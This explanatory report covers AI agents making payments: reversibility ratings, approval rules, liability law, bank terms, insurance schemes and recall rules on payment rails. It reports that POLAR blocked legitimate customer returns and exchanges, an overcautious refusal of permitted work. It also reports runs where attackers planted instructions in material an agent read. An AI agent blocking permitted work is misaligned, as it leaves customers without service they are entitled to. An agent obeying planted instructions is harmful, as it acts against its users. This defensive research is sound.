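| R0 | Nothing to undo | Act alone | Read a supplier's statement |
| R1 | Restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Change the date of a payment in the company's own queue |
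| R2 | Compensate at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Order a part from a seller with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Recover only with a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Give a colleague access to the bank portal |
| R4 | Neither recall nor compensate | Never act alone | Email one supplier's prices to another |

A supplier payment could fall into R2 or R3, depending on how the company would recover the money. If the company would have to persuade the supplier to send a refund, the payment belongs in R3 and the agent should ask every time. If the supplier's contract obliges it to credit overpayments within 30 days, the company could argue for R2. The agent would make the same tool call in both cases, so a rating of the tool alone can't determine the level. A company can therefore sometimes make payments more reversible by negotiating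 a better contract.

The researchers' registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that connect agents to other software. Of those tools, 333 are in R0 and 115 (21.5%) are in R4. The R4 share looks low because most of the tools only read information. Among the 203 that can change something, 57% are in R4 and only 15% are in R1.

Those ratings are drafts, and Sufi's own review disagreed with about half of the ones it covered. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 of the registry's R1 tools, but the review placed only 2 tools in R1. It put 65 tools in R4, compared with the registry's 34 in the same sample. He left two more tools unrated for lack of evidence, one that set up a payment recipient at Stripe and one that converted currency.

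These ratings suggest that the definitions leave a lot to judgement. Some of the differences depended on whether a reviewer counted outsiders who might have seen a change, and on who could carry out the recovery. The ratings don't show that the registry is wrong, because Sufi approved most of them in batches from an AI system's suggestions.

Whether an action can be reversed can also depend on the circumstances. In one experiment, researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved text box. Reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A single reversibility rating for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some users.

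Kang and colleagues try to allow for circumstances with their software, POLAR, which scores each action just before the agent takes it. Every step in the sequence that would undo the action gets a score from 0 to 1:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the confidence that the person who wrote the rules has in it.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
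- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *ℓ*), where *ℓ* reflects what the compensation fails to restore, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up irreversibly, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step and blocks anything below 0.80. If *w* is 0.95, a compensation scores 0.855 and passes when *ℓ* is 0.10, but scores 0.76 and fails when *ℓ* is 0.20. A person chose the weights and the threshold, so the scores reflect judgement rather than measured recovery.

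On airline tasks, POLAR raised average scores by 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1 for four of the six models, but lowered them for the two strongest. On retail tasks, scores fell for five of the six. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers can legitimately request.

Kang and colleagues also tested a version with almost no undo paths, which blocked nearly every change on the airline tasks. It raised one model's average by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The difference is too small to favour either, so calculating reversibility may have helped only by making the agent more cautious.

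A company that doubts such ratings can use its own refund history, which is direct evidence about its suppliers. Suppose it has asked suppliers to return 40 overpayments and recovered 36 of them in full. With only 40 cases, the true recovery rate could be anywhere between about 77% and 96%. If the company has a $20,000 loss limit and needs five days to find errors, those two rates give daily caps of about $17,000 and $100,000. The lower cap is the cautious choice, at least until the company has more cases. The company also can't use refunds from honest suppliers to estimate how much it would recover from a fraudster.

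### Whether reversibility rules reduce approvals

Waghmare and Sufi found that letting agents act alone on reversible actions would not have produced the expected drop in approval requests. They counted how often different rules would have stopped the agent to ask a person in recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over 1,209 harmless runs, a simple rule requiring approval before any change would have produced 1,895 requests, compared with 1,904 under their reversibility rules.

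The researchers also looked at runs in which an attacker had planted instructions in material that the agent read. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks. The reversibility rules would have stopped all 29, while the plain rule would have stopped 18. The reversibility rules caught the other 11 only because they treated a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the reversibility rules also caught 18. These were deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence about honest mistakes such as paying 7731-A.

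So few tools in the registry that change something qualify for R1 that asking about R2 and above is almost the same as asking about every change. This may be one reason the number of requests didn't fall. Saving a copy of a file before editing it can move the edit into R1, but this removed only one request from the harmless runs, and it cannot make a payment restorable.

A good reply to this result is that the researchers set no budget in this test, although the suggested policy for R2 allows an agent to act within an agreed one. They left out the part of the policy most likely to reduce how often the agent asks before making a payment. The worked policy relies on such a budget, and would let the agent make 40 payments of $500 a day without asking.

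Nobody has yet shown that such budgets reduce approvals without letting costly errors through. A company could get a first estimate by applying the proposed caps to last year's payments, then counting how many would have needed approval and how many known errors would have gone out.

Labels alone may also make people overconfident. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested an interface in *Task-State Governance* that marks actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and gives users other ways to direct an agent. The 37 participants trusted it more than a chat interface and felt better able to recover from errors, although the researchers kept the agent's results the same.

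### Small payments and prices that mislead

A cap on each payment cannot catch losses that build up slowly. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* describes an agent that buys data from online services through tiny payments that are correctly formed and final. Some of the data is out of date, but the agent keeps paying because it has no independent source to check the data against.

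A daily cap slows this loss but doesn't stop it. At $400 a day, the agent could spend $100,000 on useless data over 250 working days. The essay's remedy is to track total spending and check what each service delivers before paying it again. This works if someone can verify a sample of the data.

Keeping a running total of an agent's spending is harder when several companies handle the payments. A merchant can check that a purchase fits a signed mandate but may not know what the agent has already spent elsewhere. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, proposed shared "Intent Services" in 2026 to track cumulative budgets and recurring purchases. The proposal is still a draft, and public comments were due by 30 September.

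Budgeting for agents' mistakes, as a company might for fraud, is sensible if the mistakes are independent. If a company makes 10,000 payments of $500 a month and one in 200 goes wrong on average, it will nearly always have between 30 and 70 errors, at a monthly cost of $15,000 to $35,000. But if one fault affects every payment, the company could send $5 million to the wrong places. Caps help keep the loss from such a fault within the budget.

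Price is also a poor guide to whether anyone can undo an action. Suppose that on Monday an agent replaces a supplier's account number with one from a forged email. The change costs nothing, and a clerk could reverse it in seconds. If nobody notices before Friday's payment run, the company sends $48,000 to the fraudster. A spending cap wouldn't apply to Monday's change, and a reversibility rating might class it as safely reversible.

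For a payment, a company can combine the amount at stake with the recovery rate, which determines how much of that amount it is likely to lose. For a change that redirects later payments, the company has to consider what those payments could cost. The worked policy therefore has a person approve every new or changed account, even though the change itself is free and easy to reverse.

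## The case for refunds, insurance and liability rules

A cap limits how much an agent can lose, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Under its policy, for example, the manufacturer's agent could pay a duplicate $4,000 bill without asking anyone. People who hold the fourth view expect some errors to get past every check, so they want refunds, insurance and liability rules to settle in advance who will repay the payer.

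Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Trust* that other industries already work this way. Builders buy performance bonds, accountants carry liability insurance, and online marketplaces hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. These arrangements give customers a way to recover money when something goes wrong, such as a builder going bankrupt halfway through a job. Hua and colleagues argue that agents need something similar, because better models can make failures rarer but cannot rule them out.

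### Authorised but wrong

Payment law mostly divides payments into authorised and unauthorised. If a thief steals a password and empties an account, the payment is unauthorised and the bank often has to repay the customer. An agent's mistake fits neither category well. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update. The manufacturer's second $48,000 payment is similar. The company had allowed the agent to pay this supplier and the agent used the right login, but nobody there wanted to pay the bill twice.

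The law firm Ashfords would ask whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority. That can be hard to answer when the instructions are incomplete. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every condition the traveller set, but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the agent's provider could reply that she never said so.

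Ashfords argues that people would find agents hard to trust if users bore the loss from every payment the system technically permitted. But if providers bore the loss from every unexpected result, useful automation might cost too much. There is also a risk that nobody accepts responsibility, because one payment may involve an AI company, an app, a bank, a merchant and a data supplier, and each may have a contract that describes it as a minor intermediary.

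### What US law gives the payer

In the United States, the payer's rights against a bank or card issuer depend on the type of payment. Goodwin describes three sets of rules:

- **Consumer bank transfers.** Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a consumer gives an agent her login details so that it can make payments, the law presumes that she authorised its transfers, even those that went beyond her instructions. She is generally responsible until she tells the bank that she has withdrawn the agent's permission.
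- **Consumer credit cards.** Under Regulation Z, a payment is authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That probably covers many agents that exceed their instructions. But a cardholder can also dispute a purchase because she didn't accept the goods or because the seller didn't deliver them as agreed.
- **Business payments and wires.** Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment order, even if nobody authorised it.

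The table applies these rules to mistakes by an agent that had permission to pay.

| Mistake | Does the bank or card issuer have to repay? | Who bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with a consumer's login pays her electricity bill twice | Probably not | The consumer |
| An agent buys a coat by credit card, and the shop sends a different one | Yes, if the dispute succeeds | The shop |
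| An agent buys the wrong size of coat by credit card, and the shop delivers it as ordered | Doubtful | The consumer |
| The manufacturer's agent pays bill 7731-A by wire | Probably not | The manufacturer |

The manufacturer has little chance of recovering the $48,000 from its bank, because a security procedure mainly establishes who sent an order. If the manufacturer and the bank have agreed that each order needs a login and a digital certificate, and the agent supplies both, the bank has done what it promised. The manufacturer could still ask the supplier for the money.

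The company could also make a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin considers this the riskier area, because the statutes don't settle what happens when an agent allegedly exceeds its authority. Courts would have to apply general legal principles to what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin therefore advises providers to record what the user reviewed and authorised, and when, rather than relying only on a ticked box.

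### The UK consultation

Britain's payment rules predate AI agents, and the government is considering whether to change them. Its *modernising payment services regulation consultation*, from July 2026, asks how they should adapt and gives authentication, consent and "liability for unauthorised payment transactions" as examples. The consultation, which closed on 6 October 2026, does not propose a liability rule for agents.

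The reference to unauthorised transactions could exclude the hardest cases. If the second $48,000 payment counts as authorised, a new rule for unauthorised payments wouldn't help the manufacturer. Respondents could still raise the problem, because the question about agents is broad.

In the consultation, the government also asks about smart contracts, programs that can make a payment when a condition is met, such as paying a supplier as soon as someone signs for the goods. Tying payment to delivery could prevent some of these disputes. The manufacturer received only one delivery of parts, so a system that required a separate delivery receipt for each payment would have blocked 7731-A.

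Lawyers disagree about how much new law AI agents require. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a June discussion in which several participants thought agents extended existing problems, since the law already deals with automated trading. Others thought that agents with broad discretion raised new questions. Participants also expected contracts to determine most of the liability between businesses. The manufacturer may therefore gain more by negotiating with its agent's provider than by waiting for new rules.

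### Banks' terms and their limits

Some US banks have changed their terms to hold customers responsible for what their AI agents do. In November 2026, Citi changed its online agreement to say that customers who give outside agents access to their accounts "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents", in the words of a spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citizens and PNC made similar changes. Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. The terms also disclaim any duty to monitor agents, according to the law firm Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

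Under JPMorgan's new terms, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Hunton dates the terms to 1 January 2027, but *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (More) reports that the updated agreement took effect on 27 October 2026. It also quotes Dimon on what the terms mean for customers: "There's a liability transfer." JPMorgan and Citi block outside agents, so their terms matter mainly when an agent gets in anyway with a customer's password.

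For ordinary mistakes, Citi's terms may change less than the headlines suggest, because Regulation E already treats most transfers as authorised if the consumer gave the agent her login. The terms matter more if someone attacks the agent's provider and steals her login details. MundoNow's *Agentes de IA en cuentas bancarias* (2026) reports that Citi's warning covers such attacks. But a bank's contract cannot remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, says that a transfer by a thief who stole credentials from a third party can be unauthorised. A customer in that position may therefore have a claim despite Citi's terms.

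Hunton advises banks to show these terms prominently before a customer connects an agent, since a hidden clause might count as an unfair or deceptive practice. It also advises them to make sure they can act when a customer withdraws an agent's permission, for example by changing her login details and resetting her registered devices.

Citi's agreement adds no liability for customers who use the bank's own AI tools. This gives customers a reason to choose Citi's tools over a competitor's, although it isn't a promise to refund the tools' mistakes.

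### Refunds and rules for card purchases

Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider that offers cardholders protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The value of that protection could depend heavily on conditions the article doesn't give, such as which agents qualify, whether a poor choice counts as an incorrect purchase, and how much American Express will refund.

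Retailers may instead hold customers responsible for what their agents buy. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target now treats purchases by agents as authorised by the customer. A shopper whose agent orders the wrong lamp can presumably still return it under the store's normal policy, but she would find it harder to argue that she never bought it.

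The card networks have concentrated on proving what the user allowed. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. EMVCo's draft framework (2026) similarly addresses how to establish that a consumer gave an agent authority to buy.

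These rules should help resolve disputes in which the agent spent $300 against a $200 limit. They are less useful when the agent stayed within the limit but bought the wrong thing. Goodwin also warns that following the network's rules protects a provider from the network's fines but not from a customer's claim.

### The six banks' principles

ASB, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published shared principles for shopping by AI agents on 22 September 2026. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the banks complained about "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and about disputes that leave out some of the companies involved. The article also cites PYMNTS's finding that only 24% of consumers would let an agent both shop and pay.

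The six banks' five principles cover transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The banks propose that liability for losses should depend on where risks and errors arise. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that the principles are voluntary and have no adoption timetable. The banks plan a second paper on how to apply them, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

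This principle is hard to reconcile with the terms some banks have since adopted. If an AI company's model misreads a clear instruction, the error originates with that company, but the bank's terms leave the customer with the loss unless she can recover it from the company. TechRadar lists Bank of America, one of the six, among the banks that have changed their terms in this way.

### How the Agentic Risk Standard works

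In April 2026, Hua and colleagues published a more detailed proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS). It makes compensation part of the transaction, so the user knows beforehand what will happen if the agent fails.

Some jobs put only the agent's fee at risk. If an agent makes a slide deck, the customer can put the fee in escrow, which means that a third party holds it until someone has checked the work. Escrow isn't enough if the agent needs the customer's money to do the job, so ARS adds insurance. Hua and colleagues use the example of a user who hires an agent service to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee:

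1. The user and the service sign an agreement that sets out the task, the fee, the test for success and the deadlines for claims.
2. The user puts the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The service asks an underwriter, the company that will bear the risk, to cover the $10. The underwriter asks the user for a $0.20 premium and the service for $1 of collateral, which the service can lose if it fails.
4. The user pays the premium and the service locks up the collateral. If either refuses, the user can go ahead only by explicitly accepting the whole risk.
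5. The service receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the service succeeded, it receives its fee and gets its collateral back.
7. If it failed, the user gets the fee back. If the policy covers that kind of failure, the service may lose its collateral, and the user can claim for the loss up to the policy's limit.

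The underwriter's approval can replace a person's approval for releasing the money. But a person still has to authorise the premium for each covered job, which would be tedious for a company with 10,000 payments a month. Such a company would probably need one policy for a whole class of payments.

The result also depends on how the agreement defines failure. If the manufacturer's agreement only required the agent to pay approved suppliers against invoices on file, the evaluator could rule that the second $48,000 payment was not a failure. The agreement would have to list duplicate payments as a covered failure, and the evaluator would need the supplier's records to spot a duplicate.

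### What the ARS simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested ARS in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The underwriter estimates the chance *p* that the service will lose the user's money, *M*. It then sets the collateral *K* and the premium *P*:

*K* = *M* ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*p* − *m*)))

*P* = *p* × (*M* − *K*) × (1 + *λ*)

Collateral rises with risk and reaches half of *M* when *p* equals *m*. The number *s* controls how sharply it rises around that point. The loading *λ* is the underwriter's margin for costs, reserves and profit.

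Suppose a $1,000 job has a 10% chance of failure and the formula requires $300 of collateral. The premium is $70 with no loading and $84 with a 20% loading. Both are attractive because an uninsured user would lose $100 on average. A very safe job needs almost no collateral, so even a small loading can push the premium above the average loss. Users in the simulation compare the premium with the average loss, so they stop insuring the safer jobs first as the loading rises.

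With no loading, users insured 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. With a loading of 100%, they insured only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter stayed solvent at every tested loading of 10% or more. These loss figures exclude premiums, so they overstate the benefit to users. Much of the remaining loss also moved to the services and the underwriter.

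The underwriter's accuracy mattered even more. When it missed risky jobs, it charged too little, so more users bought cover and their losses fell by as much as 91%. In the most extreme case, the underwriter ended about $67,000 in debt. A real insurer in that position might be unable to pay claims, leaving its customers without the protection they had paid for.

Hua and colleagues didn't calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, and the 15% average they chose is far higher than the rate of duplicate payments in ordinary accounts departments. Two of the authors work at t54.ai, whose code repository hosts ARS. The simulation can show how premiums, collateral and solvency affect one another, but it can't predict what a real policy would cost.

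### Whether compensation weakens care

A company that expects a refund has less reason to prevent errors. Suppose a company makes payments of $48,000 each, one in 200 is wrong, and none of the money comes back. The average loss is $240 per payment. If a $2 review of each payment catches 80% of errors, it cuts that loss by $192 and is well worth the cost. But if an insurer refunds every error and charges the same premium either way, the company saves $2 per payment by skipping the review, and the insurer pays five times as many claims.

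Supporters of insurance can reply that the premium should depend on the company's precautions. With a 20% loading, cover would cost $288 per payment without the review and about $58 with it. The company would save about $230 on its premium by spending $2 on the review. An insurer can also leave part of each loss with the company, much as ARS puts the service's collateral at risk.

This works only if the insurer can check what the company does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using standards and certification, which would show underwriters which controls to look for. An insurer could also refuse a claim if the company's certificate had lapsed, as some cyber insurers do. This encourages companies to keep their controls working, but it leaves the payer without compensation after an error. A certificate may also show only that a company has an approver, not that the approver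 catches errors. An insurer could test this by submitting drafts with deliberate errors.

The ARS simulation gave each service a fixed chance of failure, so it cannot show whether insurance would make services more or less careful.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers also have few past losses to work from. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) criticises earlier proposals because they leave the estimate of losses outside the insurance contract. It studies how to make that estimate from an agent's recorded behaviour, the setting it works in and how much its customers could lose. Hua and colleagues also consider estimating risk a bigger obstacle than designing the payment system.

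A short record without claims is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If one payment in 200 is wrong, an insurer still has about an 8% chance of seeing no errors in 500 payments. Some errors may also have gone unnoticed. When the AI company updates its model, the old record may no longer apply.

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many customers without a loss can then cover the few who have one. If hundreds of companies use the same model, one faulty update could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

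Insurers can start with narrow policies. A policy might cover only duplicate payments to existing suppliers, up to $5,000 each and $100,000 in total. These losses are easy to measure, the total limit caps the insurer's losses from a shared fault, and the claims would provide data for broader policies. But the manufacturer would still bear most of a $48,000 loss. A participant at the Clifford Chance roundtable suggested requiring insurance for higher-value transactions. Companies most need cover for these transactions, but a pricing mistake on them would also cost the insurer most.

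### Who pays for the refund

A refund can also move the loss to someone who did nothing wrong. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the cost when a cardholder wins a dispute. A customer who dislikes what her agent chose therefore has a reason to claim that the goods weren't delivered as agreed. A merchant with too many disputes may face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. Large merchants can pass the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

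Banks have a similar complaint. Participants at the roundtable worried that regulators can impose rules only on the financial firms they supervise, which would leave those firms with most of the burden and exempt the companies that build the agents and their payment protocols.

Supporters argue that liability rules should put the cost of an error on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. An AI company that had to pay when its model misread clear invoices would have a reason to improve the model. Its prices would probably rise too, so its users would share some of the cost instead of one customer bearing the whole loss.

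A refund from the manufacturer's supplier is easier to justify, because the supplier would only be returning money it wasn't owed. Insurance could then cover whatever the supplier failed to return. If suppliers returned 90% of the money they weren't owed, the average loss on each $48,000 payment would fall from $240 to $24, and the premium could fall too.

The remaining loss may be hard to assign even under the six banks' principle. The supplier sent the same bill twice under different numbers, the manufacturer had set no rule to match the two, the accounting system accepted the copy, and the agent paid it. Ashfords advises companies to agree beforehand who checks the agent's instructions, who watches for suspicious payments, and how they will divide losses and recovery costs. If the manufacturer and its provider agreed in their contract who had to check for duplicates, they would at least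 have a starting point for dividing the loss.

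## Whether a settled payment can be recovered

The manufacturer and its provider have a loss to divide only if the supplier keeps the second $48,000. The manufacturer's bank can take back a mistaken payment on some payment rails, but on others it can only ask for the money to be returned, and if the supplier refuses, the manufacturer has to sue.

### Recall rules on each rail

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. A cardholder complains to the card issuer, which can take the money back from the merchant's bank through the card network. This is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence such as proof of delivery, but can't stop it by refusing to pay. The cardholder needs a recognised reason, such as non-delivery or a double charge, and the networks commonly allow up to 120 days to raise a dispute. US consumers also have a legal right to dispute a credit card billing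 error in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it.

ACH, the batch system that carries most US payroll and many supplier payments, allows reversals for only a few reasons. Nacha, which writes the rules, lists duplicates, wrong payees, wrong amounts and some payments made on the wrong date. The reversal has to reach the payee's bank within five banking days of the original settlement. It can take money out of the payee's account without the payee's agreement, but Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) explains that the payee's bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return one if the account is short of money. After five days, the payer's bank can still ask for the money back for any reason, but the payee's bank can refuse. Since April 2025, the payee's bank has had to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days.

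For US wires, Article 4A lets a payer cancel an order that its bank hasn't yet sent on. Once the payee's bank has accepted the payment, that bank must generally agree to the cancellation. It can agree only if the payment was unauthorised or resulted from certain mistakes, including duplicates and payments to someone not entitled to the money. It can then recover the money from the payee only as far as the law of restitution allows, so a cautious bank asks the payee before agreeing.

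Instant payments are even harder to recover. The rules the Federal Reserve proposed for FedNow, its instant payment system, required the payee's bank to make the money available immediately after accepting the payment (Federal Register, 2021). The law firm McGlinchey describes FedNow payments as irrevocable. The payer's bank can send a return request, but the request does not itself reverse the payment. RTP, a competing system owned by large banks, works in much the same way.

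Europe's instant systems have more formal recall procedures, but these still depend on the payee. Under the SEPA instant scheme for euro payments, the payer's bank has ten banking days to request the return of a duplicate payment. When a customer in Britain reports a mistaken Faster Payment, their bank contacts the payee's bank within two working days. The customer gets the money back if the payee doesn't dispute the claim.

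| Rail | When the payment is final | Who can start a recall | Does the payee have to agree? | Recall window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The merchant usually has the money within days but can lose it in a dispute | Cardholder, through the card issuer | No, but the merchant can contest it | Commonly up to 120 days |
| US ACH credit | When the banks settle, usually the same or next banking day, subject to reversal | Payer or its bank | No, but the payee's bank can refuse | Five banking days after settlement |
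| US wire | When the payee's bank accepts it, usually the same day | Payer, through its bank | The payee's bank does, and it usually asks the payee | No period in which the payer can reverse it by right |
| FedNow and RTP | Within seconds | Payer, through its bank | Yes, in practice | No period in which the payer can reverse it by right |
| SEPA instant | Within ten seconds | Payer's bank | Usually, depending on national law | Ten banking days for a duplicate, 13 months for fraud or a wrong account number |
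| UK Faster Payments | Usually within seconds | Payer, through its bank | Yes, if the payee disputes the claim | No fixed limit, but early reports work better |
| Stablecoin or other blockchain transfer | When the network confirms it, in seconds to about an hour | Nobody, under the network's rules | Yes | None |

### The second $48,000 on three rails

Suppose the duplicate payment settles on a Tuesday and an accountant notices it the following Monday, four banking days later.

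If the agent paid by ACH, the company sends a reversal on Monday evening, and it arrives on Tuesday, the last permitted day. The company also emails the supplier, because the rules require a reasonable attempt to notify the payee. If the supplier's account holds $48,000, the money comes back. If it holds only $30,000, the supplier's bank returns the reversal unpaid. The company can't ask for just the $30,000, because Nacha requires a reversal to be for exactly the original amount.

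The Clearing House (2021), which runs RTP and also processes ACH payments, says that a payer whose reversal of a duplicate bounces in this way may try again, but only within the same five banking days. If the accountant had noticed the duplicate on Wednesday, the payer could have tried again after another customer had paid the supplier. By the following Wednesday, the payer can only ask for the money back.

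The supplier might also argue that 7731-A was a separate bill, so the payment wasn't a duplicate. If the supplier's bank agrees that the reversal was improper, it has until the second banking day after settlement to return the reversal.

If the agent used FedNow, the supplier had the money within seconds. To get it back, the company's bank sends a return request, and the supplier's bank asks the supplier whether it agrees to return the money. If the supplier agrees, its bank sends the $48,000 back just as quickly. If the supplier refuses, the company has to persuade it or sue. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) treats a return as a separate payment order, so even a successful return compensates for the first payment without cancelling it.

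If the agent paid in USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, there is no bank between the company and the supplier. The company has to ask the supplier to send the money back, because only the supplier's private key can authorise that transfer. USDC's issuer can freeze tokens at an address, but it does so mainly for courts and law enforcement, and freezing the tokens doesn't return them. Consumers also have less legal protection when they pay this way. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues point out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that Regulation E's rules on unauthorised transfers haven't been extended to crypto payments.

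ACH's reversal rule helps most when the payee is slow or unwilling to return the money but still has it. An honest supplier would return the money on any of the three rails, and a fraudster who emptied the account within an hour would probably keep it whichever rail was used. But the rule allows only five banking days, and a supplier's monthly statement may not reveal a duplicate payment until weeks after that limit has passed.

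If the buyer had paid by card, it would have had months to dispute the second charge on the ground that only one delivery of parts arrived. But at a card fee of 2.5%, the supplier would pay $1,200 to receive $48,000, and would probably want to pass that on. The fee also pays for other things, such as credit, but it is five times the average loss of $240 per payment in the earlier insurance example.

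### Automatic reversals

Software that automatically compensates for an agent's failed jobs could use an ACH reversal if a job paid the wrong account. But the strict saga described earlier would take back payment for the genuine bill 7731 because the agent couldn't mark a purchase order as paid, and none of the permitted reasons for a reversal covers that.

A company that made this mistake repeatedly could face fines. Nacha treats a violation as egregious if it is wilful or reckless and involves at least 500 entries or $500,000 in total. The most serious class carries a penalty of up to $500,000 per occurrence. A software fault might not count as reckless, but a company that had ignored earlier warnings about it would have a weaker defence. The software should therefore check why a payment was wrong before it sends a reversal.

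If an agent sends a whole batch of payments twice, the company can reverse the entire file at once. According to a comparison by the payments association Macha, the company must send the reversing file within 24 hours of discovering the error, as well as within the five banking days. The 24-hour limit doesn't apply to reversals of single entries. A company that spends two days investigating before it acts could lose the simpler option of reversing the whole file.

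### Why payment systems make settlement final

The designers of FedNow and the wire systems had reasons not to allow recalls, although they presumably could have, since ACH allows some. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which central banks and securities regulators published in 2012, call for the same end-of-day finality that the Reserve Bank of Australia asked of central counterparties. They also call for each system to define the point after which a bank can't revoke a payment.

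One reason settlement is final is that banks can fail. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $50 million at the end of the day, and Bank B owes Bank C the same amount. The system nets these debts, so A pays in $50 million, C receives it and B pays nothing. If A then fails and the system cancels A's payment to B, B owes C $50 million that it hadn't set aside. If B can't find the money, C is short too, and so are any banks waiting for C to pay them. Once settlement is final, A's failure doesn't undo payments that have already gone through.

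Payees also benefit when payments are final. Suppose a supplier receives $100,000 each banking day, and any customer can recall a payment within five banking days for any reason. Customers could then demand back $500,000 at any time. The supplier would have to keep that much unspent in its account, or hold back deliveries until the five days had passed. A dishonest buyer could also collect the goods and then recall the payment. Nearly all payments are correct, and this right of recall would make them less useful.

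This is the best argument against making every payment recallable. It is much weaker against a rule like ACH's, under which an honest supplier has to return only money that arrived by mistake. Some payers misuse even this narrower rule. Nacha tightened its rules in 2021 to deter improper reversals, including those by companies that hadn't funded a batch of payments. But ACH shows that a large payment system can allow a short recall period for specific errors without making all its payments unreliable.

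### Restitution for a mistaken payment

Finality stops a bank from reversing a payment, but it doesn't settle who should end up with the money. A payer can go to court and ask for restitution, which means the return of a benefit that the recipient has no right to keep. According to the Second Circuit's *In Re* (2022), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York, state law generally requires people to return mistaken payments. Judge Park (2022), in *In re*, a separate opinion in the same case, describes three defences:

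- **Change of position.** A recipient who reasonably relied on the money may be able to keep some or all of it. If the supplier gave its staff a bonus that it would never otherwise have paid, it might have this defence. Ordinary wages probably wouldn't count, because the supplier would have paid them anyway.
- **Bona fide purchase.** Someone who gave something of value for the money, without knowing about the mistake, can keep it. If the supplier spent the $48,000 on a van, this would protect the van dealer but not the supplier.
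- **Discharge for value.** A creditor can sometimes keep a mistaken payment from a third party if the payment covers a debt it was really due.

The third defence comes from an older New York case, *Banque Worms* (1991). A bank sent nearly $2 million to repay a client's loan, although the client had changed its instructions. The loan was due and the lender didn't know about the mistake, so the state's highest court let the lender keep the money. It relied partly on the need for payments to be final, reasoning that such a recipient "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds".

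The manufacturer's supplier couldn't rely on this defence, because the first payment had already discharged the debt for the parts. But if an agent belonged to a bill-payment service and mistakenly used the service's own money to pay a customer's overdue bill, the supplier might be able to keep the payment. The service would then have to seek repayment from its customer.

Speed matters in these cases even when no recall window applies. If the supplier spends the money after the manufacturer has told it about the duplicate, it can hardly claim to have done so innocently. An agent that detects its own possible error should therefore alert someone who can notify the payee, even if nobody has yet worked out the cause.

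### Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders

The Second Circuit's ruling concerned one of the largest payment errors on record. In 2020, Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August, it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest. Some lenders were also exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a new one. The easiest way to record this in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the loan as though Revlon were repaying it in full. Staff would then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank.

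Citibank required three people to handle the transaction:

1. An employee of a contractor in India entered it. To keep the principal inside the bank, he had to set three fields, called FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. He set only PRINCIPAL.
2. A manager at the same contractor checked the entry and thought it was correct.
3. A senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval, writing, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

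As the checker released the payment, he saw a warning that funds would leave the bank. It didn't include the amount, and he expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes". Citibank sent the lenders $894 million of its own money on top of the interest.

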